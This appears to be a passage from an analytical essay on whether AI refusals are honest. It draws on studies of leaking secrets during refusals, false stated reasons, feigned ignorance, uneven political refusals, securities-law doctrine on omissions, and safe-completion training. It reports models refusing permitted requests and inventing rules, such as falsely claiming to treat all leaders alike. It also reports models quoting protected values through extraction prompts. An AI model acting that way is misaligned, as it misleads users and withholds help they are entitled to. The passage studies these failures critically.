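A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it has reorganised the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is minimising harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most of the rules on style and calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant".

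In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judges the old and new versions to be similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Explicit instructions can still override user-level rules, and the description of what root-level rules are for now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. Confidentiality therefore probably still outranks honesty. But Mowshowitz discusses the rule against lying separately, among other parts, and the five-step ranking may have changed even if the versions are similar overall. It is safest to treat the ranking as OpenAI's position in October 2025.

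Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in hard cases. Whatever its faults, the "delve" example does show the model what to do in a hard case, because OpenAI had to decide which of two rules the model should break.

### Refusals that quote the secret

All these rules assume that a model can refuse without revealing the secret, and some models can't. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied AI agents handling trade documents that companies share under contract. A certificate might contain both public details, such as the country of origin, and protected ones, such as the exporter's name.

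In one experiment, researchers put a protected value in the material a model was working from and relied on written instructions to keep it out of the model's answer. They tried 20 tasks designed to get the value out, running each one five times on each of nine combinations of model and software. Of the 895 attempts that counted, 52 ended with the protected value in the answer. The model had complied with the request in 25 of those, and in the other 27 it had quoted the value while refusing.

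An equivalent reply at the clinic would be "I'm sorry, I can't tell you that he has been a patient here since March." This is an open refusal and entirely true, so a test like MASK would not record a lie. But it reveals that he is a patient, so it does as much harm as answering "yes".

About half of the leaks (27 of 52) were refusals, but that doesn't mean half of the refusals leaked. Refusals that leaked made up about 3% of all attempts. Three of the nine combinations never leaked, and a few produced most of the leaks. In an earlier version of the experiment, 39 of 900 attempts leaked and 24 of those leaks were refusals, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single run.

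This failure is less fundamental than the one in the "delve" example. A model that quotes the secret could have refused safely but worded its refusal badly, and better training might fix that. The refusal argument is about what an assistant could say, so these leaks don't refute it. But they matter to a developer who wants to rely on it, because a model may recognise that it should refuse and still fail to protect anyone.

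Lee and Lee recommend keeping the protected value away from the model instead. In a second experiment, a separate program removed the protected fields from each document before the model received it. The models leaked protected values in 56 of 219 extraction attempts when the researchers relied on instructions alone, and in none of 219 when the fields were removed. They completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks under either arrangement, so removing the fields didn't make them less helpful.

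The clinic could similarly deny its assistant access to the patient list when it talks to strangers. The assistant could then truthfully tell every caller that it doesn't know who is a patient. In the original example, "I don't know" was a lie only because the assistant did know. The assistant could still book appointments by passing each request to staff, who would check the records later.

Removing the secret works only if the program can find it. In a set of harder documents, the protected information was in free text or scanned attachments, or somebody could work it out from details the model was allowed to see. Lee and Lee could automatically check seven of these cases, and the protected value reached the model in all seven. A clinic that hid its patient list but let the assistant read the receptionist's emails might have the same problem.

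## Refusals on political topics: false reasons and uneven silence

Refusals on political topics can leave people believing something false. This challenges the premise that refusing is honest more directly than a refusal that reveals to a caller that a man is a patient at a clinic, because the caller's belief is true. An assistant may give a false reason for refusing, or pretend that it doesn't know the answer or can't do the task. It may also refuse requests about one side of a dispute while fulfilling the same requests about the other, so that people who compare the replies draw a false conclusion.

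### What "I can't discuss that" conveys

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people convey meaning they don't state, which he called *implicature*. On his account, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating by giving as much information as the conversation needs, saying only what the speaker believes and has evidence for, keeping to the point and being clear. If a remark seems to fall short, they look for an explanation. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

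Grice treated refusals separately. A speaker can "opt out" by making it plain that he won't say more, for example by saying his lips are sealed. He isn't pretending to cooperate, so listeners don't assume he has said everything he could. Someone who quietly leaves things out is much more likely to mislead them. This supports the refusal argument, which depends on refusing openly.

When an assistant says "I can't discuss that," users still want to know why, and the phrase doesn't tell them. It could mean that the assistant lacks the information, that somebody has forbidden it to answer, or that it could answer but avoids the subject. The word "that" suggests that the topic is the obstacle, so a user might reasonably infer that the assistant would also refuse to discuss similar topics, or that asking was improper.

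Grice thought speakers could cancel an implicature by denying it. When refusing to answer, an assistant could likewise add that there is nothing wrong with the question. This works only for false conclusions that the assistant or its developer can foresee.

### Reasons that are not true

Most refusals come with a reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified refusals using ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. They recorded whether a model did the task, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it worded the refusal. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which declined 77% of the time. Another language model classified the 3,200 replies, after the researchers checked its judgement against 100 replies that two of them had classified by hand. The last column below is not part of the study, which did not test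 whether the reasons were true.

| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals | When it would be false |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful, wrong or illegal | 70% | The request is innocent |
| No reason | 23% | Never, because it claims nothing |
| The model's rules forbid it | 6% | There is no such rule |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% | The model can do it |

These were requests for help with things like violent crime, so the ethical reasons were probably sound in most cases. A model is more likely to give an unsound reason when it refuses a lawful political request.

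The best evidence of this is in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026, its researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders and governments of ten places, repeating each request five times. The models refused 34% of requests about places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and 14% of requests about places that don't. The researchers sent all the requests from Australia, where none of those laws apply.

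The table covers three of the models and shows how many times out of five each refused to write a flyer criticising a named leader. "Claude Sonnet 4" is the Board's short name for version 4.5.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
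| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one refusal about Erdoğan, Claude Sonnet 4 said that it couldn't make protest materials about world leaders, and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." That was false, since it wrote every flyer requested about Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer about Xi, saying that it did not produce content attacking specific world leaders. It wrote the same flyer in two of its five attempts, so it wasn't following that rule even for Xi.

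These false reasons may not have been lies. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not a reliable guide to what caused it. The model may have produced a plausible reason without any belief about whether it was true. Lie-avoidance would permit this, but the definition from Evans and colleagues, under which a system may assert only what it believes, would not. Their definition is more useful here because a user who relies on an invented rule is just as misled whether or not the model knew it was invented.

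A reason can also be too vague to check. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published articles about the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot cited "blocked content" without saying who had blocked it or why, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok wrote the summaries. This is one user's experience, but it shows that a technically true reason may explain very little.

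### Pretending not to know

On July 13, 2024, a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Pennsylvania. Users of Meta AI soon noticed that the assistant wouldn't discuss the shooting. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Joel Kaplan (2024), then a vice president at Meta, explained that chatbots are unreliable about breaking news and that false claims about the shooting were circulating, including claims that it had never happened. Meta therefore programmed the assistant to give a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information, instead of answering questions about the shooting. Kaplan denied any bias but understood why people might suspect it, and he admitted that Meta should have updated the replies sooner.

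"Couldn't" was true in the sense that Meta had forbidden the assistant to answer, and partly true in the ordinary sense, because the assistant's training data was older than the shooting. But the reply made Meta's decision sound like a limitation. Users who realized it was a decision had to guess at the motive, and some guessed that the company wanted to play down an attack on a candidate it disliked. Meta could have prevented both misunderstandings by giving the real reason in the reply, which was that the news was too recent for the assistant to answer reliably.

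In a few cases the assistant even said that the shooting hadn't happened. Because these replies were false answers rather than refusals, they don't count against the claim that refusing is always honest and harmless. Meta had told the assistant to refuse so that it wouldn't give such answers.

It is often hard to tell whether a Chinese model is pretending not to know something or really doesn't know. The most famous subject that the Chinese government censors is the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, covered a wider range of subjects. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on censored social media events, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and asked nine models each question 100 times. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it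 left out the key facts. The key facts about Gao Yu, for example, were that she was a journalist and that she was arrested.

| Model | Refused when asked in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Five models from outside China | 0–3% | 6–10% |

The difference in refusals is very large, but the difference in accuracy is less consistent. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at least as accurate as some of the foreign models, and only DeepSeek was clearly much less accurate than the foreign models.

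One of ChatGLM's standard refusals was "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". This reason is false if the question was who somebody is, because that question asks for objective information. Other replies didn't refuse but were false or evasive. A Chinese model said there was "no official information in China" identifying the dissident Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

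The reply about Liu may have been an honest mistake, made because the model's training data included too little about him. Decades of censorship have removed a lot from the Chinese internet, and models trained on what remains will have gaps in their knowledge. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models respond to questions about political figures, cautions that in some replies it counted as refusals, the model said it didn't know the person. If a model doesn't know the person, "I don't know" is the most honest reply available.

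But ignorance can't explain the whole pattern. Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered much less than the developer's country, although censorship should mostly affect what a model has read in Chinese. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. They think regulation is an important part of the explanation, since Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content and pass a security assessment before release, but their study can't prove it.

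A later experiment more directly rules out inability as the reason for refusing. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement. The requests came in threes, with one version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, and only the names of the cities and the government differed. If a model helps organise a petition in Canada, inability can't explain why it refuses the same request about China. Kimi, a Chinese model, supplied a detailed plan for the Canadian version of one request but directed the user to official channels for the Chinese version.

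Liu and colleagues also found that the Chinese models often avoided a request without openly refusing it. They gave heavily qualified answers or, like Kimi, recommended official channels. Such replies made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. In Grice's terms, a model that replies this way has not opted out, because the user may think no more help is available. A count of open refusals would miss these replies, and the argument for refusing doesn't justify them.

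### Answering one side only

In early September 2024, viral videos showed people asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why they should vote for each main presidential candidate. According to KENS 5's *Yes, Amazon Alexa gave reasons to vote for Harris but not Trump*, Alexa replied to the question about Donald Trump that it "cannot provide content that promotes a specific political party or a specific candidate", but it gave several reasons to vote for Kamala Harris.

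Many people took this as proof of bias. Senator Lindsey Graham (2024) wrote to Amazon's chief executive that many conservatives saw the exchange as "exhibit A" of such companies' preference for liberal causes. An Amazon spokesperson told The Washington Post that the replies were errors and that the company had fixed them as soon as it learned of them.

Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* gives a source's fuller account. Amazon's staff write manual overrides, which replace Alexa's own answers to certain questions. Alexa had answered the question about Harris before there was an override for it. Over 43 days, users had asked 14,000 times for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 times for reasons to vote for Harris. So Amazon seems to have blocked the question about Trump but overlooked the one about Harris because users rarely asked it.

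If so, Alexa misled two groups of people. It falsely told those who asked only about Trump that it didn't promote candidates, and those who saw both replies wrongly concluded that Amazon was backing Harris.

The second group needn't have been unreasonable. Suppose a viewer starts with a 10% suspicion that Amazon has rigged Alexa in favour of Harris. Suppose also that a rigged assistant would give this pair of replies half the time, and that an honest one would do so by mistake 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Amazon rigged it rises to

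(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02),

or about 74%. The viewer has reasoned correctly from a refusal to something false.

Amazon solved this by making Alexa refuse the question about Harris too, in the same words, as Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* confirmed. This made the refusals uniform and the stated reason true.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9%, 0.0% and 0.3% respectively. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government, so their refusals did not only block criticism of it.

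A user who gets one of these refusals knows about it, but people who later see the user's work may not. If somebody used Claude Sonnet 4 to produce a set of critical flyers about world leaders, the set would include Trump and King Charles but not Xi or the Saudi crown prince. Anyone who saw only the flyers might conclude that there was less to say against Xi.

A pattern of refusals can mislead even when each refusal is right. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* tested requests for election disinformation, which most developers would want a model to decline. Three older models refused a significant number of these requests, but were much more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. A conservative user could fairly ask whether the models' developers minded left-wing disinformation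 less. Developers could address that concern by making the models refuse the left-wing requests too, but not by rewording the refusals.

### Uneven refusals about identity

The evidence on personal identity is more mixed. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 downloadable models to take on one of 15 identities before doing harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. On average, the models refused 14.67% of the time as a black person, 12.34% as a white person and 4.24% as an able-bodied person. Because the first two figures are close, the refusals seem to have been a response to race in general rather than to one race.

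The averages also depend heavily on a few models. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the tasks about offensiveness, while a small Llama 3.2 model refused 0.1% and the larger Qwen 2.5 model refused none. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the choice of model and task matters more than the persona, whose effect people have overestimated. Refusals haven't fallen in every model family, though. Google's Gemma 2 models refused more often than the first Gemma models.

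Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked two image models to alter 1,002 computer-generated faces so that each person looked, for example, Hispanic and gay. Google's model almost never refused. OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30% of the requests, depending on the set of faces, and refused more often if the request said "gay" than if it said "straight". OpenAI may have wanted to prevent stereotypes about a vulnerable group. But a user who sees the model accept "straight" and reject "gay" could easily infer that being gay is improper, which is presumably the opposite of what OpenAI intended.

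Datta and colleagues made each request five times and found that OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. Random refusals like these can look like bias even if the model treats both sides equally on average. If a model refuses requests at random with probability r, the chance that it refuses exactly one of a matched pair is 2r(1 − r). At a refusal rate of 25%, about 37.5% of users who tried the Trump and Harris test would see the model refuse only one of the two requests. About half of those users would see an apparent bias towards Trump and half towards Harris, and each could post a video of it. The chance falls to zero only if the model always answers or always refuses.

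### OpenAI's rule on controversial topics

Amazon chose to refuse both questions, while OpenAI prefers to answer them. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI says that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a form of agenda. In its example, a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the model should describe the protests and their violent suppression rather than reply that it can't discuss sensitive political history.

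A model that refuses all users alike when they ask about Tiananmen still favors one side of the dispute. The Chinese government wants silence about the killings and the families of the dead don't, so a refusal gives the government what it wants.

A defender of refusing could reply that the model might decline to discuss killings by any government. That policy wouldn't single out China, but it would still most help the governments with the most to hide, and it would leave people uninformed about a lot of history. OpenAI's argument is therefore a strong reason to answer such questions, but it doesn't show that refusing is dishonest, because a refusal leaves people ignorant of the killings without giving them false beliefs.

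The argument is weaker for a request to take sides. Alexa's refusal to recommend a candidate withheld no facts that voters needed, and treating both campaigns alike was enough to make it fair. On the requests for critical flyers and limericks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was one of the more even-handed models in the Oversight Board's tests, but it still refused 23% for the freer places and 24% for the others. One of the report's tables gives higher figures for the freer places.

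The Model Spec allows models to stay silent on a subject when a government requires it. OpenAI does not let local versions of its own products override its more important rules, except to comply with the law. It promises to be open with users when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws. If it keeps that promise, a user who is refused an answer about a forbidden subject will at least be able to find out why.

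### Whether a plain refusal is enough

The obvious reply is that, in most of these cases, the assistant could have refused without also telling a falsehood. "I won't answer that" contains no invented rule or pretended ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 could have declined the flyer about Erdoğan without claiming to treat all leaders alike, and Meta AI could have said that it wouldn't discuss the shooting. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals in the study by Li and colleagues, so models can refuse this way. They cite earlier research in which users found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, but that is the loss of helpfulness expected under the refusal argument.

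This reply avoids false reasons and feigned ignorance, but it doesn't prevent uneven refusals. If Alexa had said "I won't answer that" about Trump and praised Harris, the videos would have been just as damaging. The assistant can't fix the unevenness within a single conversation, because it has no access to its conversations with other people. Only the developer can fix it, by testing matched requests and correcting the differences.

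Uneven silence can be more misleading when a model refuses without giving a reason, because the user has to guess why. Giving the true reason is more honest in these cases. Gemini 3 Pro once refused a request for a flyer, saying that it couldn't criticise the King of Thailand or violate the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy. If that was the real cause, it was a poor reason to refuse somebody in Australia, but stating it would keep the user from concluding that the king deserved no criticism. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected a reply, and to say which one.

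An uneven refusal may not count as deception if deception requires intent. A dictionary may define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false, which would include accidents. Many philosophers require an intention to deceive, as does the standard of non-deception used here. By that standard, Amazon deceived nobody if its account is true, because whoever wrote Alexa's false statement about not promoting candidates presumably believed it.

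A refusal can be used to deceive people even if the model doesn't intend to deceive them. If officials require silence about Tiananmen so that people will believe there was no massacre, and a developer complies, the officials are using the model's refusal to deceive. If they only want people not to think about the massacre, the refusal keeps people ignorant without deceiving them.

Nobody outside the companies knows what causes the pattern in the American models. The Oversight Board could not tell whether it came from the training data, attempts to make the models safer, or deliberate restrictions. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

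The companies have had the chance to learn about the problem. A developer that knows its model falsely claims to treat all leaders alike can't call the claim an honest mistake. Uneven refusals without any stated reason are harder to judge. The developer foresees that they will mislead people but may not want them to, like a man who didn't write the Junius letters but refuses on principle to say whether he did. However, the developer can correct the false impression just by fixing its model, whereas the man would have to give up his principle.

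Judging honesty by intent also gives developers a reason not to compare their models' replies about different leaders. A company that runs the tests and is slow to act on them can be accused of meaning to mislead people, but one that never tests can't be. A misleading refusal has the same effects whether or not anyone intended them. If Amazon had noticed the problem only after the election, some people would have voted believing that the company was working against their candidate. Even if the lack of intent makes such a refusal honest, the damage still counts against the premise that refusing is harmless.

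## A Supreme Court ruling on silence and half-truths

The standard of non-deception depends on what a speaker intends, which is often hard to establish. American securities law adds a test that is easier to check: whether the missing information made something the speaker did say misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously distinguished a "pure omission", saying nothing at all on a matter, from a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

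An open refusal is much closer to a pure omission than to a half-truth. But developers now train assistants to give partial answers to many requests they used to refuse, and a partial answer can easily be a half-truth.

### What Macquarie left out

Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a business that stored oil and chemicals. One of the products it stored was No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the United Nations' International Maritime Organization adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining. Its share price fell by about 41%.

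An investor, Moab Partners, sued. It alleged that No. 6 fuel oil was the storage business's largest single product and that Macquarie had concealed this. The case involved two rules made by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets:

- **Item 303** requires companies to describe, in their regular reports, any "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their income.
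- **Rule 10b-5(b)** forbids false statements about material facts. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the "statements made" would be misleading without it.

Moab argued that by breaking Item 303, Macquarie had also broken Rule 10b-5(b), which investors can enforce in court. The trial judge dismissed the case and an appeals court revived it. Appeals courts had disagreed on whether investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a missing disclosure that didn't make any statement misleading, so the Supreme Court agreed to settle the question.

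The Court decided that the rule doesn't cover pure omissions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. She also gave the example of a seller who discloses that there may be two new roads near a property but not that a third might run through it. The rule covers the statements about dessert and the two roads because they needed more information to be clear and complete.

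The Court relied mainly on the wording of Rule 10b-5(b), since a judge must identify a statement before deciding whether the "statements made" are misleading. It also pointed to a 1933 law on share offerings that expressly covers failing to state a required fact, which Rule 10b-5(b) does not.

Moab and the federal government reasonably replied that investors know Item 303 requires companies to list every known trend of this kind, so they will take a report that doesn't mention one as evidence that it doesn't exist. The Court answered that this reasoning would make every missing disclosure a half-truth and turn a rule about fraud into a rule about disclosure.

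The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether Macquarie's reports were half-truths, so the decision doesn't mean that the company behaved honestly. The SEC can still punish companies for breaking Item 303, and investors can still sue if a missing disclosure makes another statement misleading.

In *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (2025), the law professor Donald Langevoort argues that a report like Macquarie's is a half-truth. A company that describes two known threats and omits a third misleads investors in the same way as the seller who mentions two roads. But he accepts that a company would not deceive anyone if it openly said it was withholding some of the required information. Withholding it would be wrongful and presumably harmful, but investors would know there was more to learn.

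Langevoort's concession supports the refusal argument's second premise, since even a critic of the Court thinks an open refusal is not deceptive. But it counts against the third premise, because he assumes the same refusal would do harm.

### "No comment"

The Court had already considered refusals in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). According to the opinion on FindLaw, the manufacturer Basic Incorporated publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, while its representatives were meeting with another company about one. In December 1978, Basic's board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, claiming that the denials had kept the price down.

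Basic could have declined to discuss the rumours. In a footnote, the Court wrote that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading" under the rule, and that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. But it acknowledged that "no comment" may amount to an admission if a company truthfully denies false rumours and says "no comment" only when it is negotiating. Companies could adopt other policies, and the Court did not advise them which to choose. The Los Angeles Times' *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden* predicted that people would probably take even a "no comment" as confirmation of a merger.

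Such a "no comment" is an informative refusal, like the silence of the man who wrote the Junius letters. It doesn't fit the later definition of a pure omission, because in *Macquarie* the Court limited that term to silence "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning" to it, and a company's habit of denying false rumours gives its "no comment" a meaning. It isn't a half-truth either, because the conclusion investors draw is true.

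Being asked a question can also change what silence means. Langevoort describes an 1817 case, *Laidlaw v. Organ*, in which a merchant called Organ learned that the War of 1812 had ended, which was bound to raise the price of tobacco. Before selling him a large amount of it, Laidlaw asked whether there was any news, and Organ stayed silent. Chief Justice John Marshall found no general duty to disclose the news, but he sent the case back for a decision on whether Organ's response, or lack of one, had unfairly "imposed" on Laidlaw.

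An assistant is usually in Organ's position, because someone has asked it a question. By saying nothing, Organ let Laidlaw suppose there was no news. If Organ had said "I won't answer that," Laidlaw would at least have had a reason to find out more before selling.

### When there is a duty to speak

The Court's rule in *Basic* covered only silence "absent a duty to disclose". For this kind of fraud, a duty can come from a relationship of trust and confidence between the parties to a transaction, such as a company's managers and its shareholders. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Court overturned the conviction of a man who had traded on secret takeover plans, because he had no such relationship with the people who sold him their shares.

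Courts have found a duty to speak in more situations when someone sells land. In *Ollerman v. O'Rourke Co., Inc.* (1980), a Supreme Court of Wisconsin case, Roy Ollerman had paid a property developer $12,600 for a vacant lot where he planned to build a house. The excavation uncapped a hidden well and released water. According to his complaint, the developer knew about the well and did not tell him, and dealing with the water cost him about $13,300.

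Traditionally, a seller with no special relationship to the buyer could keep quiet. The judges listed exceptions that courts had already made to this rule:

- The seller hides a defect or prevents the buyer from investigating.
- The seller tells a half-truth or makes an ambiguous statement in order to create a false impression, and succeeds.
- The buyer and seller have a relationship of trust.
- Only the seller knows the facts, and the buyer has no way to discover them.

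Ollerman's complaint did not seem to fit any of these, but the court let his case proceed anyway. It observed that judges were more willing to impose a duty to disclose if the problem was hidden, the seller had special knowledge of it, the buyer reasonably assumed it didn't exist, and it mattered to the sale. Where there is such a duty, the law treats saying nothing about the well as equivalent to saying there is no well.

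The court also quoted the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. One of its rules requires a person to take reasonable care to disclose a fact basic to a deal if he knows that the other side is about to make the deal while mistaken about that fact and would reasonably expect to be told. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on their relationship, the customs of the trade and similar circumstances.

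### Deceiving without a statement

Some philosophers don't think deception requires a statement at all. In "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguish deceiving by commission, in which a person helps to cause the deception, from deceiving by omission, in which he lets it happen when he could have prevented it. There are four ways to deceive by omission, which Ollerman's purchase can illustrate:

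| What the silent person allows | How a seller could do this |
|---|---|
| Someone acquires a false belief | The buyer looks at the grass and concludes that the ground is dry |
| Someone keeps a false belief | The buyer already thinks the ground is dry, and the seller doesn't correct him |
| Someone loses a true belief | The buyer suspects that there is a well, but a neighbour talks him out of it |
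| Someone goes on lacking a true belief | The buyer never thinks about wells |

Chisholm and Feehan's account conflicts with how the Court classified the child and the cake. If the child keeps quiet so that his parents will go on thinking the cake is still in the kitchen, he deceives them by omission. Likewise, Macquarie deceived its investors if it deliberately let them go on believing that its storage business was safe.

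The last row of the table is the most doubtful, because it would make every well-kept secret a deception. The other three rows involve error, not just ignorance, and they count as deception under the standard of non-deception if the speaker intends the error.

Thomas Carson takes a narrower view in *Lying and Deception* (2010). He defines deception as intentionally causing people to have false beliefs, which withholding information usually doesn't do. A shopkeeper who doesn't tell customers what he paid for his stock has not deceived them about it. But withholding can be deceptive when someone is clearly expected, has promised or is professionally obliged to provide the information. Carson's example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money and doesn't mention it. She has caused him to believe that he can't reduce his tax any further.

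Carson holds that a duty to speak can make silence deceptive. In *Macquarie*, Moab's argument about what investors expect from Item 303 was essentially Carson's argument about the tax adviser's client. The U.S. Supreme Court held, however, that a duty to disclose does not automatically make silence misleading under Rule 10b-5(b).

The Court was interpreting one rule, though, and relied on legal reasons that don't apply to honesty in general. Carson's account is the better guide to whether people are likely to be deceived, because people who have been told to expect information draw conclusions from silence. Neither Carson's tax adviser nor Macquarie openly refused to disclose information. If the adviser had told her client that there was another exemption but that she wouldn't explain it, he would not have believed he was already paying as little as possible.

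### OpenAI on lies of omission

OpenAI's definition of a lie of omission in the October 2025 Model Spec goes further than Carson or the Supreme Court. It covers any deliberate withholding of information that would materially change the user's understanding, even if the assistant has no duty to speak and says nothing misleading. Read literally, it covers open refusals, since an assistant that declines to say whether a man is a patient is deliberately withholding material information.

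OpenAI can't mean that, because its rules on confidential instructions rank refusing above lying by omission. The natural reading is that an assistant lies by omission only if the user doesn't know it is withholding something. This fits OpenAI's rule that an assistant should say explicitly when it can't follow an instruction and then follow the rest of the request, although OpenAI makes exceptions for confidential information.

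*Confidently Deceptive* also doesn't count open refusals as deception. Its grading rules require evidence of an attempt to mislead, which a second language model looks for in the reasoning the first wrote before answering. If the second model doesn't find enough evidence, it records no deception. Its judgements agreed well with those of human graders, with a score of 0.916 for identifying deceptive replies, where 1 is perfect.

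This approach can catch an assistant whose reasoning includes a plan to mislead the user, but it is less likely to catch one that omits information to comply with a safety policy and never considers what the user will conclude. MASK would miss both kinds of omission because it tests only for explicit falsehoods.

### Training models to answer part of a request

Partial answers have become more common because developers have changed how they train models for safety. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge whether a request was safe, then either comply fully or refuse. Under the new method, the model judges whether its own answer would be safe and helps as much as the safety policy allows.

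The older approach depended too much on wording. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about setting off a firework composition from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but replied only that it couldn't help when they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply:

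1. **A direct answer**, if the request is harmless.
2. **A safe completion**, which gives general information without practical instructions, if the subject is restricted but not forbidden.
3. **A refusal with redirection**, which declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

In the second stage, the model writes answers, and two automated graders each give them a score from 0 to 1. One score, s, measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy. The other, h, measures helpfulness. The model's reward, r, is the product of the two:

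r = h × s.

A dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe answer scores low if it is useless. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering good alternatives.

The formula has no separate term for honesty. The following scores are invented to show why this matters:

| Reply to a risky question | s | h | Reward |
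|---|---|---|---|
| A full answer with dangerous details | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A partial answer that seems complete | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same answer, with a note that something is missing | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model has a strong incentive to replace the refusal with a partial answer, but an incentive to add the note only if the helpfulness grader rewards it. The grader might reward it, since Yuan and colleagues define helpfulness to include transparency about refusals. But it might also give the answer a lower score because the note draws attention to gaps.

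### What the new training achieved

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests that could be innocent or harmful and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the comparison of the experimental models, safety improved on the ambiguous requests and stayed about the same on the others.

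They also asked people to compare the models' answers to 2,000 prompts, without showing them OpenAI's safety policy. Three to five people judged each pair of answers.

| | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

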